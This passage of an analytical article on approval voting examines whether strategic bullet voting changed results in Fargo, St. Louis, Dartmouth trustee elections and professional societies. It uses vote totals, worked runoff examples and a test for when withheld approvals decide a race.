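For the 2022 mayoral race, FairVote cites a poll in which 60 percent of respondents voted for only one candidate and 30 percent reported voting strategically. Only 51 percent could identify what approval voting is, so some bullet voters may not have known they could vote for more than one candidate. The corrected count implies a minimum of 63 percent bullet voting, close to the poll's 60 percent.

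Supporters of approval voting commissioned a separate poll of 505 likely voters in June 2020. Raleigh reports that 69 percent felt able to vote for their favourite without worrying about electability. That is an advantage over plurality voting, but it has little bearing on whether voters approve anyone else.

### St. Louis

St. Louis holds an approval primary in March, and the top two candidates meet in a general election in April. In the first mayoral primary, Tishaura Jones had 57.0 percent approval, Cara Spencer 46.4, Lewis Reed 38.6 and Andrew Jones 14.4, according to approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021). Tishaura Jones then beat Spencer by 30,166 votes to 27,865.

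Both finalists advanced again four years later, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), but the average number of approvals per ballot fell from 1.56 to 1.40. This fits a prediction of more strategic voting with each election, which RCV for Colorado attributes to Nagel and another political scientist, Jack Santucci. A less competitive race could also explain the drop, and the leader in 2025 had 68 percent approval. Excluding ballots that approved all four candidates, the share of bullet votes was between 44 and 72 percent in 2021 and between 60 and 80 percent in 2025, so it may not have risen.

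FairVote cites a finding by the political scientist David Kimball that voters in majority-White wards were more likely to approve several candidates in 2021 than voters in majority-Black wards. It infers that White voters probably had more say in choosing the finalists. That inference is doubtful, because a bullet vote is not necessarily a weaker vote. Four candidates form six pairs. A ballot approving either one or three candidates changes the margin in three of those pairs, and a ballot approving two changes it in four.

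Approval voting seems more politically secure in St. Louis than it was in 2022, when the Board of Aldermen threatened to repeal it, according to the Center for Election Science, which promotes the method. By February 2026 the board was taking a final vote on whether to ask residents to extend the top-two system to special elections for aldermen, according to the City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 54 Votes In Session 2025-2026* (2026).

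### How a runoff changes the decision

When two candidates advance, their order doesn't matter, so a ballot can change the outcome only if second and third place are close. A supporter of A who approves both A and B can still choose between them if both advance.

The table applies a top-two runoff to the electorate of 100 voters, assuming that everyone votes in the runoff according to their ranking.

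| A's supporters who drop B | B's supporters who drop A | First-round votes for A, B, C | Runoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48, 59, 40 | A against B | B wins 67–33 |
| 12 | 0 | 48, 47, 40 | A against B | B wins 67–33 |
| 20 | 0 | 48, 39, 40 | A against C | A wins 60–40 |
| 24 | 15 | 33, 35, 40 | B against C | B wins 60–40 |

The 12 bullet votes that would elect A in a single round are no longer enough, because B still reaches the runoff and wins it. A's campaign needs at least 20 to push B into third place. Retaliation by B's camp is much less dangerous, though, because C could win only by beating A or B in the runoff, and would lose to either.

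This protection depends on A being able to beat C. Suppose 11 of the 12 voters who approve only B had preferred C to A. The first-round ballots would be the same, but C would beat A by 51 to 49. The 20 bullet votes that got A into a runoff against C would then elect C. Campaigns therefore need polls of the possible runoffs as well as the first round. If A would lose to C but B would beat C, A's supporters have a good reason to help B advance.

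A runoff can even give voters a reason to approve their last choice. If 12 of A's supporters approved A and C instead of A and B, the totals would be 48 for A, 47 for B and 52 for C. A would then face C in the runoff and win. In a single-round election, approving C could never help these voters. This is one way a multistage election can encourage the insincere voting that Merrill and Nagel described in 1987.

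In St. Louis in 2021, Spencer and Reed were in a close contest for second place. Spencer's supporters had a reason to leave out Reed, but they could approve Tishaura Jones at little risk because she was almost certain to advance. FairVote considers the 1.6 approvals per ballot low, given that the runoff made it safer to approve two candidates and the leading newspaper had endorsed two. In the aldermanic primaries that year, the average was only 1.1 to 1.4, so the runoff alone did not lead most people to approve a second candidate.

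California may provide a much larger test. In its June 2026 primary for governor, 61 candidates competed for two places in the general election, and the two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) describes an initiative that would let voters approve any number of candidates in primaries for state and congressional offices, with the top two still advancing. Winger's *California Initiative for Approval Voting* (2026) reported on November 19 that supporters could start collecting the 546,651 signatures they needed. They have 180 days and are aiming for the November 2028 ballot.

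With so many candidates, a voter who approves only a favourite far behind the top two gives up any influence over who advances. A voter whose favourite is close to second place has more reason not to approve the nearest rivals, unless the favourite would probably lose the runoff.

### Dartmouth and the professional societies

Dartmouth's alumni used approval voting to fill seats on the college's board of trustees from 1990 to 2007. The alumni association nominated three candidates for each election, and others could enter by petition. Several petition candidates won.

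FairVote attributes these wins to one-sided bullet voting. Petition candidates got votes from committed supporters who voted only for them, and from some alumni who would have preferred a nominee in a two-way race. The three nominees divided the remaining votes. In 2009 alumni voted by 81 to 19 percent to replace approval voting. In the next election, a petition candidate lost to a single nominee by 70 to 30 percent.

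The last approval election, in 2007, was not a simple case of vote-splitting. According to *The "bullet voting" bugaboo*, an article by supporters of approval voting, the winner had 9,984 approvals on 18,186 ballots, or 54.9 percent. Even if all 8,202 voters who didn't approve the winner had approved the same rival, that rival would have needed almost 1,800 more approvals from the winner's own voters to win.

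FairVote could still be right that some of the winner's approvals came from alumni who preferred a nominee. If so, they would have done better not to approve the winner. But the totals don't show whom alumni preferred, and the share of bullet votes could have been anywhere from 19 to 59.5 percent, assuming nobody approved all four candidates. The defeat in 2010 is weak evidence because that election had different candidates and only one nominee.

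Dartmouth students adopted approval voting for their own elections in 2011. In the first presidential race, 1,665 students cast 1,761 votes, so at least 94 percent voted for only one candidate. The winner had 41.5 percent and the strongest rival, a write-in candidate, had 38.6 percent, a gap of about 48 votes. Many students may have voted for one person simply because only one name was printed on the ballot. Students later abandoned approval voting after several presidents won with less than 40 percent.

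The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) used approval voting from 1987 to 2002. FairVote reports that about 80 percent of IEEE members voted for only one candidate, and presents the decision to drop the method as a response to tactical voting. The institute's executive director said that few members were using the option and it no longer seemed necessary. Most IEEE elections had only two candidates, and in a two-candidate race a voter with a preference always does best by approving only the preferred candidate.

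The Mathematical Association of America's 1987 presidential election is a better comparison because it had five candidates. Brams found that 79 percent of voters approved one candidate, 16 percent two, and about 6 percent three or more. The winner had 32 percent. None of these societies dropped approval voting because of an identified election in which strategic bullet votes changed the winner.

### Does approval voting turn into plurality voting?

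FairVote claims that in contested elections few people will approve more candidates than there are seats to fill, so approval voting will revert to working like plurality voting. It also cites Bucklin voting, an older method that adds second choices to the count if nobody has a majority of first choices. In 16 statewide primaries in Alabama between 1916 and 1930, FairVote found that an average of 87 percent of voters gave only one choice.

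The Center for Election Science replied in comments to Colorado officials that even if 90 percent of voters cast bullet votes, the other 10 percent could still change the result. It added that voters approve more candidates when more are running. The table at the start of this section partly supports the second claim. Voters approved more candidates on average with four running than with three, but they approved fewer in Fargo's seven-candidate race for mayor than in either four-candidate race in St. Louis.

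*The "bullet voting" bugaboo* argues that bullet voting is more common with ranked ballots than with approval ballots. In San Francisco's 2007 mayoral election, 53 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, whereas only 11.1 percent of participants in a 2002 French study of approval voting approved only one. But no office was at stake in the French study, and FairVote reports that 71 percent of voters ranked several candidates across many more ranked-ballot elections. San Francisco's election does show that bullet votes can be common even where a second choice cannot hurt the first.

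FairVote also told supporters of approval voting that people take years to learn to bullet vote. The article responds with the example of the papal election of 1605, when cardinals approved an average of at least 3.5 candidates each, even though cardinals had used a similar method for three centuries. This is a poor comparison because a pope needed two-thirds of the votes and the cardinals could keep voting until someone had them.

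A more useful test is whether there were enough second approvals to affect the result. The table gives the deciding margin in each contest, which in St. Louis is the gap between second and third place. The final column assumes nobody left the race blank.

| Contest | Deciding margin | Approvals beyond one per ballot | Bullet votes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | about 700 | 19,036 | 4,783 |
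| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 4,918 | about 6,500 | about 11,000 |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 3,473 | 25,090 | 19,481 |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | about 7,600 | 7,736 | 25,931 |
| St. Louis Ward 3, 2025 | about 244 | 441 | 1,183 |
| St. Louis Ward 11, 2025 | about 281 | 154 | 998 |

Approval voting in effect worked like plurality in two St. Louis races. For Ward 11, approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025) gives the top two candidates 64.6 and 36.6 percent and the third 12.2 percent. The same two would have advanced if each voter had kept only one approval, because there were too few extra approvals to close the gap between second and third. For the comptroller's race, approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) gives the three candidates 49.6, 48.0 and 25.4 percent. Limiting each voter to one approval could have changed the top two only if nearly all of the extra approvals had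 belonged to the second-place candidate.

The other races are less clear. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025) puts second and third place 15 points apart in Ward 3. Extra approvals could have decided second place there, but only if most of them favoured the same candidate. In the 2021 mayoral primary, the number of extra approvals was seven times Spencer's margin over Reed. Plurality could therefore have produced different finalists, though this doesn't prove that Reed would have reached the runoff.

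FairVote's example from Ward 17 in 2021 also counts against its claim. One candidate had 69 percent approval in the primary and another had 46 percent, so at least 15 percent of voters approved both. The second candidate won the runoff, which FairVote takes as evidence that approval voting can't identify the winner of a two-way race. The criticism is fair, though more people may have voted in the runoff. But this is a different problem from bullet voting, and nearly the opposite if many people approved both finalists while preferring the eventual winner.

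Fargo's mayoral race is weak evidence for Smith's claim that voters there chose close to the ideal number of candidates. He used a simple model to predict 1.4 to 1.9 approvals per ballot and thought the reported average of 1.59 fit well. The corrected average of 1.37 is just below his range. Even a perfect match would have shown little, because the average could have matched if Mahoney's supporters approved too many candidates and Dabar's supporters approved too few by voting only for Dabar.

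### What would prove that bullet voting changed a result

Strategic bullet voting changes who wins a contest between two candidates if

**approvals strategically withheld from the loser − approvals strategically withheld from the winner > the winner's margin.**

In the running example, 12 of A's supporters withhold approval from B, nobody withholds it from A, and A wins by one vote. If those 12 had also approved B, B would have won by 11, so the bullet votes changed the winner. To tell whether this happened in a real election, researchers would need the vote totals and a reliable survey of whom voters would have approved without considering strategy.

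Fargo's 2020 commission race is the city's most plausible case of strategic bullet voting changing a result. If the survey's 30 percent applies to the minimum of 4,783 bullet voters, about 1,400 people cast strategic bullet votes, twice Preston's margin over Grindberg. But to change the result, they would have had to withhold at least 700 more approvals from Grindberg than from Preston, and the survey's published results don't show which candidates they chose not to approve.

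Strategic bullet voting almost certainly didn't decide the 2022 mayoral race. Even if 30 percent of all voters, about 5,200 people, had voted strategically, nearly all of them would have had to withhold approval from Preston, and almost none from Mahoney, for their votes to decide the race.

If 30 percent of bullet votes in St. Louis in 2021 were strategic, as in Fargo, then the minimum number of bullet votes would include about 5,800 strategic ones. To change the outcome, three-fifths of these voters would have had to withhold approval from Reed, and none from Spencer. This is possible, especially if there were many more bullet votes than the minimum, but there is no evidence that it happened.

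There is a plausible account of how bullet voting could have helped petition candidates in the Dartmouth trustee elections, but there is no count of the approvals that voters withheld. None of these modern elections therefore meets the standard.

The best historical case is the US presidential election of 1796, although it didn't involve bullet voting in the strict sense. Federalist electors deliberately withheld enough votes from Pinckney to cost him the vice presidency. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo* points out that every elector voted for two people. Those who left out Pinckney gave their second vote to someone else.
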